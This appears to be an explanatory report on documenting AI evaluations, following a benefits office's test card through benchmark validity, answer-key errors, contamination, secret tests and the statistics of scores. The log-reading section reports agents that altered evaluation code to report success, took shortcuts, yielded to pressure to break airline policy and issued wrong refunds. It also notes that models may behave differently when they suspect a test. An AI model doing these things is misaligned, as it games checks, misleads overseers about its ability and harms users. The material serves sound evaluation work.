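| Total (L) | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Horizon | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

Agent B has the longer horizon, but METR would treat its score as misleading. An agent that fails 30% of the tasks that take a person a few minutes should not complete 20% of those that take weeks. This pattern suggests a fault in the test, and nobody could see the pattern from the horizon alone.

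METR acknowledges weaknesses in the protocol. It had not tested experimentally whether the horizon rises smoothly with a model's abilities. A developer could also get a reassuringly low score by putting little effort into elicitation, without knowing anything about the test tasks. METR suggests that outsiders could do the elicitation or check the developer's report.

### Reading the logs

METR's check of failed runs can uncover scores that are too low, but finding scores that are too high also requires reading the successful runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can credibly evaluate agents without examining logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent received, did and produced. They read hundreds of public logs from well-known agent benchmarks and compared the problems they found with those in reports from METR, UK AISI and others.

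| Problem | Examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up answers | Web-browsing agents found the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face | Too high |
| Shortcuts and tampering | Coding agents read later versions of the code they had to fix; others altered the evaluation code to report success | Too high |
| Missing or faulty tools | Tool errors accounted for upwards of 50% of failed tasks in some tests; adding missing tools often improved results by over 10% | Too low |
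| Scoring faults | Faults led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one benchmark and Claude Opus 4.5 by 17% on another | Too low |
| Costly actions | Customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount | Hidden by a pass-or-fail score |

Kirgis and colleagues group these problems by the conclusion they undermine. The first four make the score a poor measure of the agent's ability. The last concerns whether a capable agent is safe to use. A third group concerns whether ability carries over to actual use, as when an agent that is otherwise improving still fails on pop-up windows.

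They also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers under a written policy. Of its 50 tasks, 25 had faults. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that the models had a pass^5 score of about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. A score that low is expected if no agent could reliably pass those tasks, but removing tasks that were merely difficult would also raise the averages. The search did start with tasks that agents almost always failed, but the researchers checked each task by hand and a separate team had already found many of the same faults, so most of the correction is probably sound.

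The logs also showed that in 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in, even though their pass^5 scores were similar.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks can't replace reading the logs, because nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. Reading logs can be expensive, since they may be very long and testers often need a model judge to read them, which brings all the problems of model judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a few logs closely is more informative than spending the same money on extra runs. That seems right for a first look, but a claim about how often something happens needs a larger sample and labels that people have checked.

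The *logs* field should give the logs' location, who may see them, how many were read and how testers chose which ones to read. The Network adds that testers should report any log in which the model writes that it may be in a test, because the model might behave differently with real users.

### The protocol part of the office's card

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | To inform the decision whether to buy the assistant; typical accuracy of the product as delivered |
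| Items | All 400 questions, each used once; none dropped |
| Prompt | Question pasted unchanged into a new conversation; no added instructions |
| Elicitation | None; five practice questions, not among the 400, to try out the procedure |
| Limits and attempts | One attempt; 60 seconds; no follow-up questions |
| Tools | As in the technology part; none switched off or restricted |
| Scoring | Right only if everything the claimant needs in order to act is present and correct; two caseworkers marked each answer separately |
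| Scorer check | Caseworkers agreed on 386 of 400 answers; a senior colleague decided the other 14. A model judge, tried on 100 answers, missed 4 of 9 wrong ones; not used for the score |
| Refusals and crashes | Both count as wrong; 3 questions blocked by filters, no crashes |
| Plan | Sent to the internal auditor on 28 October 2026 |
| Changes | 30 October, after the practice questions: an answer with the right amount but the wrong deadline now counts as wrong |
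| Logs | All 400 conversations and both sets of marks kept; auditor has access |

Staff changed the marking rule before they asked any of the 400 questions, so they could not have chosen the change for its effect on the score. The office counted 36 questions as wrong, including the three that the filter blocked. If the auditor decides that the filter was right to block those three, anyone can recalculate the result.

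The ban on follow-up questions made the test cheaper and easier to mark, but somewhat reduced its external validity. In practice, a claimant who gets an unclear reply can ask again, and the assistant might then correct itself or make matters worse. This test cannot show which is more likely.

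## Recording the test data and what the test measures

The benefits office's card now identifies the assistant and the test procedure, but staff could follow that procedure exactly and still measure the wrong thing. The data part of a card describes where the test items came from and why answers to them are evidence of the ability the testers want to measure.

### From construct to score

To design a benchmark, testers name a construct, define it precisely enough to test, choose items that call for it, and pick a metric that turns the answers into a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, as an example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, limited to school problems that need only basic arithmetic. The items are short word problems, and the metric counts answers that exactly match the key.

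A score can become misleading at any of these steps. A model that reasons well may still fail a GSM8K problem because it misreads the story or makes an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues suggest assessing reading and reasoning separately, and letting the model answer with an expression that the scoring software calculates. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as evidence of logical reasoning.

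A card should have an entry for each step:

- Construct: a name for it, such as "mathematical reasoning".
- Definition: what counts as showing that ability, and which aspects of it the test leaves out.
- Items: how they call for the ability, and what else they demand, such as a strict answer format.
- Metric: why this way of scoring fits the definition, and which differences between answers it ignores.

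The benefits office defines its construct as "answering claimants' questions", which could mean stating the right rule or telling claimants what they have to do. The marking rule on the card fits only the second meaning, so the definition should specify that one.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well published benchmarks handle these steps. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model (GPT-4o mini) narrowed them further to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

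One reviewer coded each article with a standard set of questions about the construct, the task, the metric and the authors' claims. A second reviewer sorted the responses into simpler categories, and the first checked the result. Almost every article had a weakness somewhere. The eight recommendations that came out of the review appear here with the related findings:

| Recommendation | What the reviewers found |
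|---|---|
| Define the construct | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only the construct | 21.1% required a structured answer format, which can be hard for a model in itself |
| Choose representative items | 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain; another 27.0% did so in part |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% took items from existing benchmarks |
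| Prepare for contamination | New questions similar to GSM8K's produced markedly lower scores |
| Use statistics to compare models | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Analyse the errors | GSM8K's authors did not; later researchers who did so used the results to improve models |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% offered any evidence |

On these figures, only about two in five benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The reliance on convenient data also matters, because it can limit what a score predicts. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

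The percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer independently coded 46 of the articles, agreement averaged 0.52 after a correction for chance, where 1 would be perfect. Many of the questions called for judgement, such as whether a definition is contested. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, including some that buyers are likely to see in advertisements. But moderate disagreement among reviewers is unlikely to explain such wide gaps in statistics and in evidence of validity.

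### What to record about the items

A data record needs at least the following:

- Source and date: who wrote the items, or where the testers found them, and when. ISED gives the example of a question asking who is the current Prime Minister of Canada, to which the right answer changes.
- Population: the larger set of possible questions that the items represent, and how the testers chose from it.
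- Languages: which ones the items use, and whether anyone translated them.
- Difficulty: how the testers judged it, and how many items there are at each level.
- Reference answers: who wrote them, with what expertise and from what source.
- Error rate of the answer key: how many reference answers someone rechecked, and how many were wrong.
- Known gaps: the kinds of question or user that the test misses.

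Testers are probably most tempted to leave out the test's error rate, because an answer key looks authoritative. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on Arabic-centred AI, cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU contain errors. In ArabicMMLU, a similar test, wrong answer keys limit the achievable score to about 96%. Translated tests are especially prone to errors because translation can change which answer is right.

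These errors matter more as models improve. If a model scores 91% on a test in which 6% of the answers in the key are wrong, up to two-thirds of its apparent mistakes could be errors in the key. *HLE-Verified* (2026) measured the effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Correcting faulty questions and answers raised the accuracy of eight models by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points, and by 30 to 40 points on the faulty items.

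Benchmark authors rarely revisit their answer keys, and later benchmarks copy the errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use patterns in models' answers to look for wrong keys. Stronger models should do better than weaker ones on a sound question, so if they do worse, the key may be wrong. Of the questions flagged this way, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) also used response patterns to flag questions for expert review on nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty.

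Both methods need answers from many models, so an organisation testing one product has to ask a second expert instead, who should work independently of whoever wrote the key. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tests in which a model applies written rules to a case, found errors shared by the processes for generating and checking reference answers. Similarly, two caseworkers who have learned the same wrong reading of a benefits rule would agree with each other.

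### BenchmarkCards and automatic drafts

A tester who uses an existing benchmark can take much of this information from its BenchmarkCard, if it has one. The template covers the data's source, size, format and languages, how people or software labelled it, quality checks and unsuitable uses. According to the card for BBQ, a test of social bias, its 58,492 examples were built from handwritten templates and cover only certain kinds of bias and US English. The BenchmarkCard template has no separate field for the date of the items, the error rate of the answer key or contamination, so testers have to add those themselves.

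Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini draft cards for 100 benchmarks from the published papers, then asked the papers' authors to check them. Of the 25 who replied, 10 found everything correct or asked for only minor clarifications. The others' corrections included dataset sizes, data sources and descriptions of the labelling, so a buyer should not rely on an unchecked draft. The authors mostly liked the format. In separate interviews, ten benchmark users most often asked for an example question and answer, which the template did not include.

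*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) adds an automatic check. The software gathers a benchmark's paper and its entries in public catalogues, and a language model drafts the card from them. The software then splits the draft into small factual statements and searches the sources for evidence on each one. A program called FactReasoner scores each statement from 0 to 1, where scores near 0 mean the sources contradict it, scores around 0.5 mean they do not settle it, and scores near 1 mean they support it. Low-scoring statements go back to a language model for rewriting or to a person for correction.

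This process can catch invented details but not omissions. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a benchmark mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions about Portuguese. A card that listed only Portuguese would pass the check. The check also cannot detect errors in the original paper, and Hofmann and colleagues do not report how many errors it catches. Its reliability matters because these automatic cards now supply the benchmark descriptions on the coalition's website, according to EvalEval's *What Evaluation Cards is built on*.

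### Contamination and how to detect it

Developers can include test items in training data unintentionally, because they collect text from much of the web. Removing exact copies does not solve the problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes experiments in which altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data. Test items in training data can have a large effect on scores. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recall an informal test from 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming competition site and none of ten recent ones.

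Researchers look for contamination in several ways:

- Overlap: they search the training data for text from the test. Outsiders rarely have access to that data.
- Probability: they check whether the model finds the test's exact wording suspiciously predictable. Like the tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues, this needs probabilities that most services withhold.
- Canary strings: a benchmark's authors put a unique marker in its files. If a model can reproduce the marker, it has probably trained on them, as *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* explains. A copy of the questions without the marker would escape notice.
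- New items: they compare scores on the published questions with scores on fresh questions of the same kind.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in evaluation, reports that the overlap and probability methods become less reliable when the training data contains paraphrased test items. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested detectors on models that had gone through several stages of training, as commercial models do, and concluded that the detectors could not consistently verify exposure to a benchmark. Detection is even harder in models that reason at length before they answer. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained advanced reasoning models on test questions with worked reasoning, and the detectors found almost no trace of this training.

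A card that reports "no contamination" should also name the check, what the tester had access to, how often the check raises false alarms, and how much time passed between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training data. The dates are often the best evidence, because a model cannot have trained on a question written after its training data ends, although it may have trained on something very similar.

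### Held-out items

Held-out questions are those a benchmark's developers do not publish. If a model scores 90% on a benchmark's public questions and 78% on held-out questions of the same kind, the gap suggests that exposure to the public questions inflated the first score, and 78% is the better estimate of the model's ability.

This reasoning fails if the held-out questions are harder. Authors can avoid the problem by writing all the questions together and choosing at random which to keep back. For benchmarks whose authors published every question, *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes writing a new set years later, then applying four statistical tests for signs that the two sets differ in kind. Sets that pass may still differ in ways the tests did not detect.

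ISED recommends that authors always hold some data back, but says that evaluators still disagree about how much. Holding back a small amount may not be enough, because a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. *CapBencher* points out that developers can overfit even a private benchmark if they repeatedly submit models and adjust them in response to the scores. It proposes publishing benchmarks so that anyone can evaluate a model, but without fully revealing the right answers.

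### NIST's tests on sequestered data

Another approach is to give the whole test to a neutral body that never releases it. NIST (2026) published the road map for such a programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), on 24 July. Organisations with unpublished data can submit a dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer models for testing. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the scores. The data providers learn how leading models perform on their kind of work without running an evaluation themselves.

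AITE started with three tests and one model, which NIST's *AITE Test Results* calls "Example Model 1". Lower scores are better on all three:

| Subject | Task | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices) | Judge whether a measurement shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error: 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
| Human genome | Judge whether a set of genetic variants is entirely correct | 10,000 | Average error rate: 0.5606 (0.5492–0.5721) |
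| Public safety | Judge whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost: 0.0688 (0.0309–0.104) |

The metric for the genome result gives equal weight to the rates of two kinds of error. If it is a simple average, as its name suggests, the example model did worse than a model that gave the same answer every time would. Such a model would never make one kind of error, always make the other, and score 0.5.

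According to NIST's *FAQs*, the programme has few datasets and tasks so far, and readers should not expect a model to perform similarly on new ones. Some generalization may become possible with many more datasets and tasks, and NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds. The scores are not endorsements of any product. In the current phase, NIST is accepting very few additional tests and models.

Sequestering test data largely removes the concern that the model may have seen the answers, but it does not improve external validity. A buyer would still need to know how closely the video frames in NIST's test resemble those from the buyer's own cameras.

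### What to publish and what to withhold

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking it. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) describes a choice between public datasets that end up in training data and private ones that limit access and depend on goodwill.

ISED advises publishing as much as possible by default and withholding three kinds of material. The first is datasets that are dangerous in themselves, such as questions and answers about making weapons. The second is details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, which could serve as instructions for misuse. The third is ordinary test items that would lose their value if developers trained on them.

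How much evaluators should withhold depends on the audience. The public should get enough information to understand the result, but nothing that would help someone misuse a model. Governments, oversight bodies and other trusted organisations can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. When a dataset is dangerous, ISED wants evaluators to withhold it and publish an account of how they made and validated it, a description of its contents and, where possible, invented examples. Evaluators who withhold an attack method should still describe the test, but in terms general enough that readers can't work out the method. If test items are at risk of contamination, evaluators can publish some of them and leave the rest with an impartial third party.

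Critics of secret tests object that outsiders cannot reproduce the results, study the errors or confirm that a model never saw the items. Outsiders also have to trust the people who run the test, who may have a commercial interest in the outcome. Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which ranks models on private datasets and also supplies training data to AI developers. The training data it supplies might resemble its tests, and outsiders cannot check.

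Truong, Wang and colleagues reply that a test's content, including its questions, answers and scoring rules, can be private while its design is public. The design includes what the test is meant to measure (the construct) and the evidence that scores reflect it. They point to the SAT, a US university admissions test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades, so outsiders can judge whether the test is useful without seeing the questions.

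The reply answers only part of the objection. A published design would not reveal a wrong answer key, and researchers found the errors in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam by reading the questions. Secret tests therefore also need an independent auditor who can read the questions in confidence. The trusted organisations on ISED's list would suit this role. Supporters of full openness would rather publish everything and keep adding new questions. That could work where new questions are cheap to write, but questions that need scarce experts would be expensive to replace.

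Keeping test questions secret is also hard, because evaluators of a commercial model normally have to send their questions to its developer's servers, where the developer could record them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind and four partners tried to solve this by running a model and a test together in a sealed computing environment. Google could not see the questions, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts from the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. This method protects the questions from the developer, but the public still cannot check their quality.

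### The data part of the office's card

Staff at the benefits office wrote all 400 questions themselves because real enquiries contain personal details that they did not want to send to the supplier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Construct | Answering claimants' questions about benefits |
| Definition | Giving everything the claimant needs in order to act, correct under the rules on the test date; tone and advice on individual records excluded |
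| Metric | Share of questions answered correctly; an answer with one serious omission counts the same as one that is entirely wrong |
| Source and date | Six caseworkers wrote the questions, 5–23 October 2026; claimants wrote none |
| Population | Topics in the office's 212 guidance pages; staff chose the questions by judgement, not at random |
| Language | English only; no translations |
| Difficulty | Routine (300): one rule applies. Complex (100): two or more rules interact |
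| Reference answers | The same six caseworkers, from the guidance; two of them later marked the assistant's answers |
| Key errors | A policy officer from outside the team rechecked 100 reference answers, chosen at random, before the test; 2 were wrong and the officer corrected them; 300 not rechecked |
| Contamination | Questions never published, and written after the model version's date of 20 August; no other check |
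| Known gaps | No spelling mistakes, missing facts or questions that the guidance does not answer; the 3:1 split may not match the mix of real enquiries |
| Disclosure | Public: this table and the five practice questions. Auditor: everything |

The policy officer's check suggests that about six of the other 300 reference answers are wrong. If all six led to a right answer being marked wrong, the assistant's true score would be 370 out of 400, or 92.5%. Errors in the reference answers are therefore a fairly small concern, unless the policy officer shares the caseworkers' misunderstandings.

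A larger problem is that caseworkers wrote the questions. They know the official names of benefits and which facts affect a claim, so their questions tend to contain what the assistant needs to find the right page. They also wrote every question from the same guidance that the assistant searches, so the test can't show whether the assistant would report that it has no answer or invent one when the guidance doesn't cover a question. The office should describe the 91% as a result for well-formed questions that the guidance covers.

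All 400 questions have also passed through the supplier's service, and the supplier may have kept them. If staff repeat the test after an update, a lower score would still be a useful warning. A higher score could mean that the assistant had improved or that the supplier had trained it on the questions, and the office would need new questions to tell which.

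## Recording results and their uncertainty

The benefits office's assistant answered 364 of 400 questions correctly, or 91%. Staff could take this score as a measure of how well the assistant handles these particular questions, or of how well it would handle the many similar questions they might have written instead. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

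The two quantities need separate intervals because generalized accuracy has an additional source of uncertainty. Both are uncertain because a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because staff may have happened to write unusually easy questions. If they asked each question a thousand times, they would know the benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but they still wouldn't know whether the questions were unusually easy.

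Benchmark accuracy is the right measure when the system will face only the questions on the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions. Most buyers want generalized accuracy, since claimants will not ask the same 400 questions that are on the test.

### The interval around 91%

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the usual calculation, which treats the items as a random draw from a much larger population. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the true value by chance. When each answer is either right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. For the office, √(0.91 × 0.09 / 400) is about 1.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from roughly 88% to 94%.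 If many offices each drew 400 questions from the same population and used this formula, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true generalized accuracy.

ISED wants almost all evaluations to report such intervals. Narrowing one takes many more questions, and the office would need 1,600 instead of 400 to halve the standard error. A repeat of the test with 400 new questions would have its own sampling error, so a score anywhere from about 87% to 95% would be weak evidence that the assistant had changed.

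The formula works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a system answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the system can never fail. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for the same result. For the office's 400 questions, the Wilson interval is 87.8% to 93.4%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

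Related questions can cause a larger error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that correcting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The office wrote 400 questions from 212 pages of guidance, so many of them share a page. In the worst case, they would form 200 pairs in which the assistant got both questions right or both wrong. The test would then have only 200 independent results and a standard error of 2.0 points. Staff should record which page each question came from so that others can make the correction.

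### The statistical model in NIST AI 800-3

Keller and colleagues also estimate accuracy with *generalized linear mixed models* (GLMMs), which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple model of this type, similar to the one in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* but without its terms for scaffolds, is:

log(pᵢₘ / (1 − pᵢₘ)) = aₘ − dᵢ + gᵢₘ

- pᵢₘ is the probability that system m answers item i correctly on any one try. The left side of the equation converts it to log-odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit. A probability of 50% becomes 0, and 95% becomes about 3.
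- aₘ is the ability of system m.
- dᵢ is the difficulty of item i, which is the same for every system. The model treats difficulties as random draws from a bell curve centred on zero.
- gᵢₘ is how much better or worse system m does on item i than its ability and the item's difficulty would predict, perhaps because its training covered the topic unusually well. This is also a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero.

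Suppose a system has an ability of 3 and no special strength or weakness on these items. It has a 95% chance of answering an item of average difficulty correctly, and a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 3. Software finds the abilities and the spread of difficulties that best fit the results. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢₘ over the items in the test. Generalized accuracy is the average of pᵢₘ over all the items that could be drawn from the bell curves, weighted by how likely each is.

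Evaluators can then separate two kinds of variation. Let B be the variance between items, meaning how much a system's chance of success differs from one item to another. Let W be the variance within items, meaning how much its results differ from one try to the next on the same item. If testers ask n independent items K times each, the squared standard errors are:

- for benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)
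- for generalized accuracy: (B + W/K) / n

Asking each question more times reduces only the part of the uncertainty that comes from W. The office asked each question once, so it can't separate B from W. Its interval of 88% to 94% accounts for both, so it is an interval for generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the usual formula gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) gave narrower ones, with similar estimates of the scores. On GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could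 therefore correctly report that its model beat a rival's on that test without having good evidence that it would do better on a new set of similar questions.

The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions were the hardest on GPQA-Diamond, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Results varied more from question to question on the tables, and more from try to try on the fallacies. Keller and colleagues compared languages in the same way, using Global-MMLU Lite.

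The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that item difficulties follow a bell curve. Evaluators can check some of these against the results. They can't use the results to check whether the items are a random draw from the population they care about, because the results cover only the items that someone chose. The six caseworkers chose their questions by judgement, so the office's interval applies at best to other questions that the same people might have written from the same guidance.

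An interval also leaves out uncertainty from any condition that testers did not vary. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated how consistently 22 agent benchmarks would rank the underlying models if the scaffolds changed. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testers who want to rank models across scaffolds need to test more scaffolds.

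### Comparing two systems

Suppose the office gives the same 400 questions to a second assistant, which answers 374 correctly, or 93.5%. Its interval runs from about 91% to 96% and overlaps with the first assistant's, but overlap is a poor general test of whether one assistant is better. ISED suggests that overlapping intervals may leave no statistical reason to think one model is better, which is sound for its example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100.

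One reason is that chance errors in two separate scores partly cancel. The assistants' margins of error are 2.8 and 2.4 points. Checking whether their intervals overlap in effect adds these margins, giving 5.2 points. The correct margin for the difference between two independent scores is smaller, at √(2.8² + 2.4²), or 3.7 points. If the second assistant had scored 95%, the intervals would still have overlapped, but the interval for the difference would have run from 0.5 to 7.5 points in its favour.

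Comparing the assistants item by item is more sensitive still:

| | Second assistant right | Second assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant right | 360 | 4 | 364 |
| First assistant wrong | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 374 | 26 | 400 |

The assistants got the same result on 382 questions, so they differed on only 18. The second assistant did better on 14 and the first on four. If the office ignored the pairing, the interval for the 2.5-point difference would run from −1.2 to 6.2, which includes zero. With the pairing, it runs from 0.4 to 4.6, which is reasonable evidence that the second assistant is better on questions like these. Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for both assistants, so an unlucky choice of questions lowers both scores.

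If the interval for the difference between two systems includes zero, that does not prove the systems are equal. To claim that they are close enough, the office would have to choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the whole interval falls within it.

Asking each question many times can let a paired comparison detect much smaller differences between models. Wang calculates that, on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, an unpaired test can detect a difference between two models scoring near 50% only if it is at least about 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

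Comparisons among several systems need a further correction, because each additional pair adds another chance of a false positive. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models. Uncorrected tests of the six pairs produced at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. He also compared six small models on 1,497 real questions. Five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ before the correction, and three of those differences remained significant after it.

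### Asking each question more than once

A score of 91% from one try per question could come from either of two very different systems. One has a 91% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on each try. The other always answers the same 91% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest.

| | Every question right 91% of the time | 91% of questions always right |
|---|---|---|
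| Expected score on one try | 91% | 91% |
| Chance of five right answers in a row on a random question | 62% | 91% |
| Standard error of benchmark accuracy, one try | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Standard error of generalized accuracy, one try | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard error of generalized accuracy, five tries | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |

The 62% is 0.91 to the fifth power. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and testers have to repeat questions to find out where.

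The difference affects what a buyer can do about the errors. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* points out that an organisation can target failures that always occur on the same tasks. If the assistant always failed on questions about two overlapping benefits, the office could send those questions to a caseworker, but it could not do this with errors that might occur on any question. Two claimants in the same position might also get different answers, which a public body would find hard to defend.

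A few tries per question are usually enough to narrow the interval. Miller gives an example in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two tries per question reduce the variance of the score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of tries reduces it by more than two-thirds. He advises against lowering the temperature setting to get steadier results, because this can change the score and no longer tests the system as people will use it.

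### Reliability in agents

The Princeton comment is based on research in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for general assistants, and on 26 checked tasks from τ-Bench Airline. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, the researchers reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random. They also asked the agents how confident they were in each result.

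The consistency score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency remained low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success, improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-Bench and very small ones on GAIA.

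Rabanser and colleagues describe reliability as independent of capability, but under their formula very accurate agents must be fairly consistent. An agent with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1 on consistency, but one with 91% accuracy must score at least 0.67. Measuring consistency separately is therefore most informative for agents that still fail often, as many do on long tasks. The study used only two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, so other agents built on the same models may behave differently.

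The confidence results matter to anyone who hopes an agent will ask for help when it needs it. In recent models, average confidence is now closer to the actual success rate. On GAIA, however, confidence does not distinguish the tasks an agent completed from those it failed noticeably better than before, and in some of the newest models it does so less well.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, layout or details. The researchers, who work at Google, put every question to 18 models six times. From the results they calculated the probability that a model would answer all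 four questions in a family correctly on four tries each.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On average, they had an 86% chance of getting all sixteen answers in a family right. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% when all sixteen answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second.

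Some of this fall is expected, because a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Most families with a failure had only one problem question, so a developer who tested one version of each question would have missed many of the failures.

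Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low cut its score for complete families by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks.

The study shows that models with similar single-try scores can differ greatly in consistency. The 86% is not an estimate of reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they used to develop the test had failed it. The figure also doesn't show that people would do better. Four people tried each original question once, and 90.8% of their answers to the questions kept in the test were right. Someone who made errors independently at that rate would get sixteen in a row right only about a fifth of the time.

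### Subgroups and kinds of error

A card should report results for each group of items or users for which performance might differ, with the number of items and an interval for each. The assistant's 96% on routine questions has a Wilson interval of 93% to 98%. Its 76% on complex questions has a wider interval, 67% to 83%, because the test included only 100 of them. A reader can use both scores to recalculate the overall score for a different mix of questions.

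Testers should classify errors by kind and severity as well as count them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can make an agent look good even if it causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations they found on τ-Bench.

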